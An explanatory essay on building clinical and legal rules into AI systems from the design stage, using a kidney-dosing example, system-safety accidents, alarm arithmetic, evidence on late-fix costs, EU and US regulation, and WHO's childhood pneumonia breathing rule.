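# Designing medical and legal rules into AI systems from the start

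## What it means to design safety in from the start

Doctors use AI systems to choose treatments, read scans and write notes, and lawyers use them to search case law and draft documents. Both professions work under rules set by medical bodies, legislatures, and individual hospitals or firms. Designing safety in from the start means working out which of those rules a system must follow, and what must be true for it to follow them, before anyone builds it. The alternative is to build the system first and add checks later, which many engineers think is less safe. That view combines several ideas, and it helps to separate them before looking at any evidence.

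People use the word "co-design" for two different practices. In system co-design, a team decides a system's hardware, data, algorithm and operating environment together, because each limits the others. The operating environment is the people, workload, equipment, networks and procedures around the system. In expert co-design, domain experts such as nurses, doctors or lawyers help decide what the system must do, rather than only checking the finished product. A team can do either without the other. For example, engineers could match sensors to software very well without speaking to a nurse, and a panel of doctors could write careful rules for software whose data feed nobody had examined.

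The components work only if certain facts hold in the clinic or the law office, and it is mostly the experts who know whether they do.

### The kidney-dose example

Kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a normal dose can build up to a toxic level in a patient whose kidneys are failing. Suppose a hospital wants software to prevent this for one drug. Similar products exist, such as the screening tool in *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*, which raises an alert when a doctor prescribes certain blood thinners to a patient whose kidney function falls below 30 millilitres per minute. The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The hypothetical hospital counts a GFR below 30 as severe impairment.

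The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied the standard vocabulary for this kind of problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It separates three sorts of statement:

- The **requirement** (R) is a condition in the world that must hold when the system is in use. Here: no patient with severe kidney impairment gets a full dose.
- The **specification** (S) is what the machine itself must do. Here: if the kidney value on record is below 30, block the full dose.
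- The **domain assumptions** (D) are the facts about the setting that the specification relies on. Here: the record matches the patient's real kidney function, and a blocked dose does not reach the patient by some other route, such as a phone call to the ward.

The three belong together in one relation:

$$D, S \models R$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In every situation where the assumptions and the specification both hold, the requirement must hold too. Write *g* for the patient's true kidney function and *k* for the value on record, and the argument for the hospital's software has three steps:

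1. If *g* < 30, then *k* < 30. (assumption)
2. If *k* < 30, the software blocks the full dose. (specification)
3. If the software blocks the full dose, the patient does not get it. (assumption)

Taken in order, the steps give the requirement, and only the middle one concerns software. The program has no access to *g*, which is why Zave describes the environment as "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

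Suppose a patient's value was 55 in March and has fallen to 22 by October, but nobody has repeated the test, so the record still shows 55. A doctor orders the full dose, the software checks 55 against 30, and the order goes through. Step 1 was false, but step 2 held exactly, so a tester who compared the program with its specification would find no bug.

*Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, describes a real accident of this kind, the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software was meant to stop pilots from engaging the thrust reversers in the air, which was a sensible requirement. The code matched its specification, which treated the plane as airborne unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet, windy runway, neither condition held for several seconds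 after touchdown, so the software blocked the reversers even though the plane was on the ground, and the plane overran the runway.

A kidney test result can also be out of date without anyone having been careless. KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), from an international body that writes guidance on kidney disease, recommends testing patients at least once a year, and more often if they are at higher risk and the result would affect treatment. A clinic could meet the yearly minimum and still have a result that is eleven months old.

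### Where the repair goes

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) sorts repairs by which of the three statements changes. Its example is a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, but the same sorting applies to the hospital's software. The hospital could change the specification, so that the software holds any order when the newest value is more than a week old. It could narrow the requirement to patients whose impairment shows up in a recent test, which would accurately describe what the software does but leave the October patient unprotected. Or it could state the assumption openly and restrict the software to wards that test every patient daily.

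If the hospital wants to keep the original requirement, it can change the hardware, the data, the algorithm or the environment. For hardware, it could add a bedside creatinine device, which KDIGO suggests as an option where laboratory access is limited or where testing on the spot helps the clinical pathway. The data would need a date beside every value and results from outside clinics. The one-week limit is a change to the algorithm. To change the environment, the hospital could make someone responsible for getting a test done before the drug is given. The pharmacists in *Comparison of Drug-Related Problems in COVID-19 and Non-COVID-19 Patients*, who advised rural German intensive care units remotely, asked for a current creatinine value in every consultation.

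These repairs depend on each other because each part of a system limits the others. The one-week limit is useless if the database stores values without dates. If the database stores dates but there is no quick way to get a test, the limit leaves patients waiting for a drug they may need, and busy staff will probably find a way round it.

Even all four together can miss a recent decline in kidney function. Estimated kidney function lags behind real changes, as KDIGO notes, so this morning's sample can look fine in a patient whose kidneys began to fail overnight. VA/DoD's *Clinical Reference for CKD Medication Management and Dosing* (2025), from the US veterans' and defense departments, therefore tells prescribers to consider the trend and the clinical context, such as a sudden kidney injury, along with the estimate.

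### What the experts add

An engineer working alone might think of stale records. Other broken assumptions are much harder to spot from outside medicine. Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, describe one that sits inside the number itself. Laboratories usually report kidney function scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, while dosing generally depends on the patient's absolute function. The conversion is simple:

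$$\text{absolute value} = \text{reported value} \times \frac{\text{body surface area}}{1.73}$$

One of the paper's illustrative patients, a frail older woman with a body surface of 1.37 square metres, has a reported value of 58 and an absolute value of 46. By the same arithmetic, a woman of her size at the invented hospital with a reported value of 35 would have an absolute value of about 28. The software would still allow her the full dose, even if her test were only an hour old.

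A pharmacist or kidney specialist would raise this in the first meeting and might also object to the block itself. *How to improve drug dosing for patients with renal impairment*, a trial of dosing software in family practices, warns that strict automatic dose reductions for two common classes of blood-pressure drug suit a patient only if the software has the reason for the prescription, because doctors use these drugs to lower blood pressure and to protect the kidneys. If the reason is missing from the data, a hard block can take away treatment the patient needs.

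Some real systems had expert help early. The kidney-dosing rules in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* came from literature reviews and a panel of a nephrologist, a pharmacist and a general internist, who went through the hospital's whole list of drugs. But the rules started in an inpatient setting, and the study looks at their use in 36 primary care practices. Hospital patients tend to have blood tests far more often than people who see a family doctor, so even with experts involved from the beginning, an assumption that was safe on the ward would need checking again in primary care.

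Obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde describes in *From Worlds to Machines*, is a method for drawing out what domain experts know about how an assumption could fail. It involves negating the assumption and looking for everything that could make the negation true. If the assumption is "the record is current", the causes might include a missed yearly test, a result stuck at another hospital, or a sudden illness. Domain experts then judge how likely and how serious each cause is. The method works only on assumptions somebody has written down, and in machine learning many never are. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Knauss, 2025) gives the choice of training data as a typical place where assumptions go unstated.

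### Guidelines, protocols, statutes and duties

The requirement in the example was already clearly defined. Real rules come in several forms that differ in force (the consequences of ignoring them) and precision (how much they leave to judgment). A rule can be strong on one and weak on the other.

A clinical guideline is a set of published recommendations for managing a condition, worded to show how strong they are. KDIGO uses "we recommend" for stronger recommendations and "we suggest" for weaker ones, and adds ungraded "practice points". The guideline is more precise in some places than in others. The practice point closest to the invented hospital's problem reads "Consider GFR when dosing medications cleared by the kidneys", and gives no drug, threshold or dose. For finerenone, a drug for kidney disease in diabetes, the same guideline gives starting doses by kidney function and a potassium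 level above which to stop, though it describes the potassium thresholds as conservative. Prescribers also don't always follow guidelines. *Adherence with Dosing Guideline in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* found that those at one Dutch hospital followed the national kidney-dosing guideline in only 53.9% of cases at discharge.

A protocol is a fixed local procedure that binds staff because their employer adopted it. It is often a guideline with the missing details filled in, such as halving the dose when a test result is below 30, or testing first if the patient hasn't been tested that week. This makes it the easiest of the four to turn into software. It is also the most local, since another hospital nearby may have chosen different numbers.

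A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. Some provisions are exact, such as a notice period in days, while others use words like "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case. Official drug information can also be both binding and vague, though it is not a statute. Dworakowska and colleagues call Europe's official product summaries legally binding, yet many of these refer to "severe" kidney impairment without defining "severe". A stored copy of a statute can also become outdated, as stored kidney values can. Software that checks an eviction notice against housing law relies on its copy being the version in force.

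Professional duties are the least precise kind of rule. A doctor owes patients reasonable care, and a lawyer must not mislead a court. These duties fall on the individual professional, and courts and professional bodies judge afterwards, on the facts, whether that person met them. A doctor who can see that a patient's kidneys are failing cannot use an on-screen kidney function reading of 55 as a defence.

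A design team that misses these differences will turn advice into a prohibition by enforcing the word "consider" with a hard block, or make a legal requirement seem optional by implementing a statute as a pop-up that users can dismiss.

### When the system is only right some of the time

The relation D, S ⊨ R requires a system to meet R in every case, which systems that learn from data rarely do. Nobody writes out a trained model's behaviour line by line, so Bennaceur and colleagues treat some failure as expected. Requirements then take the form "in at least so many per cent of cases", which van Lamsweerde considers much harder to reason about. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) concluded from interviews with four data scientists that anyone writing such requirements has to understand the performance measures. Three of these measures matter most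 here.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are true cases.

Guidelines sometimes state such targets in ordinary words. KDIGO advises clinics considering a bedside device for detecting protein in urine to check whether it gives a positive result in 85% of people who have a significant amount. This is a sensitivity target, and a device that flagged everybody would meet it. The invented hospital's requirement has the same flaw, since software that blocked every dose would satisfy it. The hospital therefore needs a second requirement about patients who should get the full dose.

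Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the setting as well as the test. Suppose a model flags likely severe impairment in patients with no recent result, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have the condition, it flags 45 of them and 95 others, so about 32% of its alarms are true. At a clinic where 10 in 1,000 have the condition, the same model flags 9 of them and 99 others. Only about 8% of its alarms are true there, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them.

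### Retrofits, and products built on a language model

A retrofit is a safety measure that a team adds after the main design or training is finished. If the invented hospital ran its software for a year, found the stale-record problem and then added the one-week limit, the limit would be a retrofit. If the database already stored dates, the late fix would take a few lines of code and work as well as the same limit added on day one. If it stored only the latest number, the hospital would have to rebuild its records. *Safety*, another chapter of *Machine Learning in Production*, states as a general rule that designing safety in is easier than patching problems found in testing. That's a reasonable starting guess, but to confirm it, someone would have to compare the same measure added early and added late, because the success of a well-designed system doesn't show whether adding its safety measures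 later would have been harder.

Designing safety in from the start is also more than a single step at the beginning. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process in which requirements can shape every later stage of development, and developers can go back from those stages to revise the requirements.

The meaning of designing safety in from the start is less clear when a product is built on a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general data. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour, such as how it answers questions or what it refuses to do. A hospital or law firm usually buys access to a model after both pretraining and post-training are finished. The buyer can still use retrieval, which means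 finding relevant documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers.

Safety can be designed in from the start when developing a model or when designing a product that uses one. A model developer can bring medical or legal rules into pretraining or post-training. A product team takes the model as given and designs everything around it, much as van Lamsweerde allows the "machine" to include components bought from someone else. Suppose the invented hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions. Before writing any code, the team decides that retrieval will supply the dosing protocol and the latest kidney value, and that a separate fixed rule will check every draft. These measures are part of the product's design from the start, but they are all retrofits to the model.

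The team also makes new domain assumptions that retrieval finds the right protocol, that the protocol is current, and that the model follows it. The old assumption remains. If the newest value on file is the 55 from March, with no date beside it, retrieval will give the model that 55.

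## The engineering argument for designing the whole system together

Safety engineers usually defend system co-design on three grounds: accidents often come from interactions between working parts, early choices close off later repairs, and people who know a setting can see hazards that developers miss. If all three are true, a team should settle the hardware, data, algorithm and operating environment together, with domain experts present, before building anything. But the evidence is uneven. The best-known supporting claim, that late fixes cost far more than early ones, found little support in its largest test.

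### Accidents in which every part works

A central idea in system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson helped pioneer, is that an accident can happen even when every part works. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The software in the Warsaw crash was reliable but unsafe, because it would have blocked the reversers every time on a runway that wet and windy.

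Leveson describes safety in terms of controllers, which are people or machines that act on a process to keep it out of danger. Dobbe lists what a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the current state, and a model of how the process behaves. The invented hospital's software had a sensible goal and could block an order, but it couldn't observe the patient's current kidney function because the only value it could read was seven months old. The doctor is also a controller, with a separate model of the process. If the doctor assumes that the software checks for recent tests, and the developers assumed that doctors order them, nobody makes sure the tests happen, even though neither the doctor nor the software has malfunctioned.

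A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 had a similar structure. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. US accident investigators, whom Dobbe quotes, found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. An attentive driver might have made up for the first problem, but the car's design allowed both at once.

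How a system's parts are combined matters more when some of them use machine learning, because those parts are less dependable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, compares image classifiers with safety-critical software. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition test, while safety standards can require failure rates below one in a billion. Such standards typically count failures per hour of operation and ImageNet counts mistakes per picture, but the gap is enormous on any conversion. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to cope with wrong outputs.

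It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from interactions. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years "can be traced to requirements flaws, not coding errors". But a record of accidents leaves out systems that had the same mismatches and never had an accident, as well as coding errors that testers caught in time. Dobbe also warns that people judge operators too harshly once they know the outcome, and they surely judge designers too harshly as well, because a missing requirement looks obvious after a crash. The record is good evidence that testing parts separately isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that a team would have spotted the particular interaction before building the system.

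### An alarm, a second test and the staff to run it

A worked example avoids the problem of hindsight, since all the numbers are known in advance. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients (1%) have a dangerous condition, and the hospital installs an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The alarm finds 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also goes off for 5% of the 9,900 patients who don't have the condition, which makes 495 false alarms. The positive predictive value is

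$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%$$

so about six alarms in every seven are false.

The hospital then buys a second test, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and gives it to everyone the alarm flags. If its errors are independent of the alarm's, it confirms 72 of the 80 true cases and wrongly confirms about 50 of the 495 others:

$$\frac{72}{72 + 49.5} \approx 59\%$$

Most of the remaining alarms are real. But the second test wrongly cleared eight patients whom the alarm had caught, raising the number of missed cases from 20 to 28. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to missed patients and what false alarms lead to, which are questions for clinicians.

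So far the example has assumed enough staff to run 575 second tests. Suppose there are only enough for 400, and they test flagged patients in no particular order. They reach about 56 of the 80 true cases and confirm about 50. Someone then tries to catch more cases by making the alarm more sensitive. At the new threshold, it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 90 true cases and 990 false ones. The staff still run 400 tests, but a smaller share of the flagged patients are ill, so they confirm only 30 cases.

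| Arrangement | Patients flagged | True cases confirmed | False alarms left | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 575 | 80 (no second test) | 495 | 20 |
| Alarm, then second test for all | 575 | 72 | about 50 | 28 |
| Alarm, then staff for 400 tests | 575 | about 50 | about 34 | about 50 |
| More sensitive alarm, staff for 400 tests | 1,080 | 30 | about 37 | 70 |

With the lower threshold, the alarm flags more ill patients but the hospital finds fewer of them. Hiring more staff or restoring the old threshold would help. The software could also pass on its risk scores so that staff can test the highest-risk patients first. Lowering the threshold would then do no harm, because the first 400 patients tested would be the same at either threshold. This only works if the alarm produces a score and the screen shows it.

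The choice of second test also matters, because the 59% predictive value assumes the two tests err independently. If dehydration can trigger both tests, for example, the second might rule out only half of the false alarms, leaving about 248 and reducing the predictive value to about 23%. A very accurate test that uses the same blood sample could be less useful to this hospital than a less accurate one that measures something else.

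The device, the threshold and the staffing therefore have to suit each other, and a team that picks each on its own merits can end up with a bad combination. However, the calculation does not show that they should be chosen early. A hospital could run the alarm for a year, look at the queue and change the threshold in an afternoon, but replacing a device it had bought for every ward would take far longer. The argument for choosing early needs the further premise that early choices prevent later repairs.

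### Whether late fixes cost more

Engineers often state that premise as a rule that the longer a mistake stays in a system, the more it costs to fix. The National Academies call late errors "far more costly to fix" but give no figures. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or to related work. Boehm's cost curve came from large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and for the larger projects it showed costs rising a hundredfold even before delivery. A later paper listed nine studies of the effect, but according to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

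They then ran their own test on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time and, for each defect, recorded the phase in which it arose and the phase in which they removed it. If the rule held, defects that survived into later phases should have taken much longer to fix, but any increase was small or inconsistent.

This seriously weakens the general rule, but the projects were very different from a hospital AI system. The median project lasted about two months and produced 4,200 lines of code. All of them used the same management method, in which developers review their work at every stage. The method came from the employer of two of the paper's four authors. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Most importantly, the analysis stops at delivery, so it excludes the changes a hospital makes to software its staff already use.

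The paper also defines the effect strictly, requiring a fix in a late phase to take longer than in all the earlier phases combined. A fix that took ten minutes in each of the first four phases and twenty in the fifth would not meet the definition, even though the time had doubled.

For larger systems the evidence is mixed, and most of it can't be checked. Menzies and colleagues mention workshops where participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but nobody supplied the raw data. At one NASA centre, certain minor defects took an average of 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Costs also rose slowly on a missile defence system with a million lines of code, and Boehm credited the team's decision to deal with the riskiest parts of the overall structure first. If that's right, early design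 kept late fixes cheap, but this is only one project, and the explanation comes from the author of the original curve.

AI systems can also be hard to change late for other reasons. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of technical debt, the extra work that developers' shortcuts create later. They sorted it into 31 types and connected these with six safety hazards and twelve security weaknesses. One familiar type is the undeclared consumer, another system that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. If a hospital's bed-planning software uses the kidney alarm's output in this way, anyone who changes the alarm's threshold also changes the bed plan. Debts like this can stay hidden until something fails, so they are plausible causes of expensive late repairs, although the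 classification doesn't estimate what those repairs cost.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some choices, such as which sensors to install and which data to store, are hard to reverse. Many others aren't. Cost is also only a proxy for safety, and none of this evidence addresses whether a late safeguard, once in place, protects patients less well than an early one.

### What people in the setting can see

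Leveson traces many requirements flaws to the distance between the people who understand the physical system and the people who write its code. When a company outsources its software, the two groups work in different organisations, and a requirement can get lost at each extra step of communication. Dobbe describes a gap between written procedures and actual practice, which can remain even when everyone works in the same building. Designers assume that staff follow the written procedure, but staff change procedures for good reasons, such as a lack of time or the discovery of a safer way. For example, a nurse would know that the night shift phones in urgent orders, but an engineer working only from the manual might not.

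With machine learning, missing knowledge is harder to notice because so little of it is written down. The National Academies explain that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Anything the developers didn't think to collect is therefore missing from the specification. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse with military veterans or rural patients. Staff at a rural clinic could have described how their patients differ before anyone collected the data.

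The committee suggests starting with a catalogue of scenarios covering all the conditions in which the system will work, and specifying the training data needed for each. For the kidney software, one scenario might be a patient with no test on file and another a patient whose kidneys are failing quickly. Error targets can then be stricter in the scenarios where a mistake would do the most harm. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, and treats agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid.

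Experts can also agree and all be wrong. Menzies and colleagues cite an article that found 146 medical practices that later trials reversed within ten years. They make a similar point about engineers with their own small survey, in which professional developers rated eleven rules of software development and agreed most strongly with the rule that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early. Experts are probably more reliable on what happens in their workplace, such as which records go stale, than on which treatment or design works best. The premise needs only their knowledge of the workplace.

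Safety engineers, like clinicians and lawyers, may be absent when AI systems are designed. The National Academies found very little contact between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, and concluded that the two groups must reconcile their methods, standards and cultures.

### Remove the hazard, then guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers customarily try to remove a hazard by design first. If they can't, they add protection, and they warn people about whatever risk is left. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) uses the example of an airship. Leaving out the hydrogen removes the danger of fire, whereas equipment to stop hydrogen from igniting only controls it. The paper sorts safety measures into four strategies, all of which could apply to the kidney-dose problem.

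| Strategy | General example | For the kidney-dose problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Prescribe a drug that the kidneys do not clear |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its expected load | Block the full dose below 35 instead of 30 |
| Safe fail | Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers | If there is no recent test, hold the order and call a pharmacist |
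| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Train prescribers to check the date of the test |

The measures come in this order because each needs more domain assumptions than the last before its specification can guarantee the requirement. A drug that the kidneys do not clear will not build up in these patients, however old the test is. A block protects them only if the record is current. A warning depends on that too, and on a doctor who reads it, believes it and has time to act. Tesla warned drivers to stay engaged, but this did not prevent the Florida crash.

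Removing a hazard can have drawbacks, since a substitute drug may work less well or have other side effects. Hazards can also be hard to remove from a learned model. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models whose workings people can read and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. They accept that this may reduce accuracy on standard measures. In their view, explaining and repairing an opaque model afterwards isn't inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

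They also point out a weakness in a common safe-fail method, in which the model declines to answer when its confidence is low. The usual measure of confidence is unreliable for a patient unlike anyone in the training data, so they would always send such cases to a person.

The engineering argument rests on reasoning about designs rather than on patient outcomes, and much of it remains a plan. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, calls for making safety a "first-class design objective" in learning algorithms. But it lists the basic steps as unsolved, including how to define safety for a given setting and how to build that definition into an algorithm. On healthcare, it warns that any new patient may differ from the training data, and that there are no adequate statistical tools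 for evaluating a model that keeps retraining on new data.

Standards bodies and lawmakers have still adopted this order. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, puts safe design first, protective measures second, and safety information and training third. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out a similar sequence for systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that use the system. Risk management must continue throughout the system's life and take in data from its use.

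These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include tools that help judges research and apply the law, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Medical device makers had lobbied for a separate route but did not get it, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

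An early question for decision support software in the United States is whether it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) summarizes the test, which is that the software should rely on ordinary clinical information, offer options rather than commands, and make its reasoning clear to the clinician. The 2026 guidance is slightly looser than the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the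 other criteria.

These criteria affect the design. A kidney tool that advises the prescriber might qualify for the exemption, but one that blocks the order is less likely to, because it looks more like a command. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption also excludes software that processes a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic device, so connecting the tool directly to a bedside creatinine device could change its legal status. A team that chooses its safeguards on engineering grounds and asks a lawyer afterwards may unintentionally design a regulated device.

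### Objections

Many developers would say that people learn what they need from a system by using it. Much of the support for this view comes from the National Academies, whose committee expects many safety-critical systems to face situations that nobody foresaw, such as new diseases, and finds that some assumptions behind a learned component "cannot be checked prior to deployment". Working systems also change, and Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who concluded that they tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money. If these developers are right, a long requirements phase mostly produces careful guesses, and the time would be better spent on a cautious release and quick corrections.

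The reply is that learning from use takes preparation. A hospital can discover the stale-record problem after launch only if the software logs the date of each test and somebody reviews the logs. The committee calls for an "outer loop" that detects new situations, gathers data on them and retrains the model. This is a good argument for designing the means of correction early, but it also means accepting that much of the correction will come later.

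General-purpose language models are a harder case, because their developers train them before anyone has chosen an application. The National Academies note that it is hard even to describe the range of conditions in which such models operate, and Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design", partly because reasonable safety requirements are hard to impose on them. If system co-design means designing the algorithm together with the rest of the system, most people building products on language models can't do it.

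Defenders can answer that a product team can still design everything around the model, and the National Academies weigh a component's error rate against what it would take to handle its errors elsewhere. Neither point shows that safeguards around a model work as well as safeguards trained into it. Experiments on adding safety early or late in training could answer part of that question.

Retrofits are also easier to update. When a medical body revises a threshold, a hospital that keeps its rules in a separate file can make the change the same day, whereas changing a rule the model learned in training may require retraining and new tests. Menzies and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary software, where modern tools have made late changes much easier than in the days of punch cards. This seems right for rules that change often. But the hospital can swap the file only if someone designed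 the software from the start to read its rules from one, and it can do so safely only if it knows what else depends on those rules.

The most awkward objection is that if early choices are hard to reverse, as the argument assumes, early mistakes are too. A hospital that buys 200 bedside devices in its first month, or writes one specialist's preferred threshold into a supplier's contract, has made some of its least informed decisions the hardest to change. Article 9 could add to the problem because it requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, although it also requires regular review.

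A sensible team would make a decision early only when waiting would cause more trouble. For example, storing the date of every test takes little work and lets the team wait for data before setting the exact age at which a result is too old. This makes the argument more reasonable but its benefit less certain, because at the start, when the team knows least, it has to judge correctly which decisions can wait.

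### What theory cannot show

Theory can show that a particular combination would fail, as the alarm calculation does, and can help a team decide where to look. It can't show how often real hospitals and law firms run into such combinations, or how many of them a team would have foreseen if it had met earlier. Comparing finished products doesn't easily show whether starting early makes systems safer either, because teams that start on safety early are probably more careful in general, and may have more money and more patient managers, so their systems might have been safer anyway. Even a randomised trial can leave the question open. The trials of ePOCT+, a children's tool built from guidelines and tests, compare the finished tool with usual care, and no group of clinics used the same tool with its safeguards added late.

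## Turning clinical guidelines and legislation into executable rules

Guideline panels and legislatures write for trained readers, who fill small gaps in a text without noticing them. A computer can't fill those gaps, so somebody has to rewrite the text as an executable rule, one that a computer can apply, and settle every point the original left to the reader. Even a very simple rule has several such points. A team that does this before building anything else can still take the difficult points back to doctors or lawyers, and can choose its data and screens to suit the answers.

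### Counting a child's breaths

Pneumonia is a leading cause of death in young children, and many of the clinics that treat them have no X-ray machine. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asks health workers to count breaths. WHO's *Manual for the Health Care of Children in Humanitarian Emergencies* (2008) gives the thresholds from Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a guideline for treating sick children under five in basic clinics. A child with a cough or difficult breathing has "fast breathing" at 50 or more breaths a minute if aged 2 months up to 12 months, and at 40 or more if aged 12 months up to 5 years.

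The treatment depends on the breath count. A child with fast breathing and no sign of severe illness is classified as having pneumonia and gets an antibiotic to take at home. A child with a cough but no fast breathing is classified as having a "cough or cold" and gets no antibiotic.

Write *a* for the child's age in completed months and *r* for the number of breaths in one minute. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule becomes:

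$$\text{fast breathing} \iff (2 \le a < 12 \,\land\, r \ge 50) \,\lor\, (12 \le a < 60 \,\land\, r \ge 40)$$

Few guideline rules convert this neatly, but a programmer who had only those two lines would still have to guess what to do in several ordinary situations:

- The child is crying, which spoils the count. The instructions on WHO's draft digital form for this rule ask for a calm child. A worker who can't get a count can record that and try again later in the visit.
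- The child is asleep. Pakistan's Ministry of National Health Services' *Assess and Classify the Sick Child Age 2 Months to 5 Years* (2019) has staff count first and wake the child afterwards.
- Nobody knows the child's age. The code behind the draft form, by Delcroix (2023), in *WHO Clinical Care in Crisis Implementation Guide for Children*, takes the age in months as a computed value, so it needs a date of birth or an estimate.
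- The child turns one today. OppiaMobile's *Assessing coughs or difficult breathing*, a training text, settles this explicitly: at exactly 12 months the limit is 40.
- The child is wheezing. WHO's manual has staff give a drug that opens the airways, up to three times, before they classify pneumonia. The child may then have two counts, and the two lines don't specify which one to use.
- Nobody has counted at all.

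Some of these are easier to handle than they look. A child's unknown age matters only if the breath count is between 40 and 49, because every child in the guideline's age range counts as breathing fast at 50 or above, and none does at 39 or below. In that range, the software could ask the mother whether the child has had a first birthday.

A missing breath count is more dangerous. WHO's draft decision table labels a coughing child "cough or cold" if the child meets the conditions for neither severe disease nor pneumonia. If nobody has entered a count, "fast breathing" is not true, so a program that followed the table literally would send the child home without antibiotics. WHO's accompanying design prevents this by asking for a count whenever a child has a cough and the fast-breathing value is empty. But that safeguard is in the order of the screens, so a team that copied only the rule into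 its own software would lose it.

### From guideline text to running software

WHO calls its method for this kind of translation SMART guidelines, short for standards-based, machine-readable, adaptive, requirements-based and testable. Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021) set out its five levels in *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, and the breathing rule can illustrate them.

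| Level | What it contains | The breathing rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1, narrative | The published guideline | The two lines in the manual |
| L2, operational | Decision tables, a data dictionary, workflows | A row: cough, fast breathing, no wheeze, nothing severe, therefore pneumonia |
| L3, machine-readable | Code and standard data formats, tied to no product | A formula comparing the count with the limit for the child's age |
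| L4, executable | Working software | An app that asks for the count and shows the result |
| L5, dynamic | Algorithms trained on data | A model that learned from past patients which children need treatment |

WHO gets from L1 to L2 by producing a digital adaptation kit, a package of documents and spreadsheets that any software team can use. *Transitioning to Digital Systems* (Tamrat, Ratanaprayul and colleagues, 2022) describes how WHO made the first four. For pregnancy care, a clinical expert broke each recommendation into "if/then" statements. For family planning, partner organisations watched health workers on the job in several countries to check that the workflows matched real practice. The data dictionaries and decision logic took the most effort, partly because the guidelines lacked detail and the team had to keep going back to the people who wrote them.

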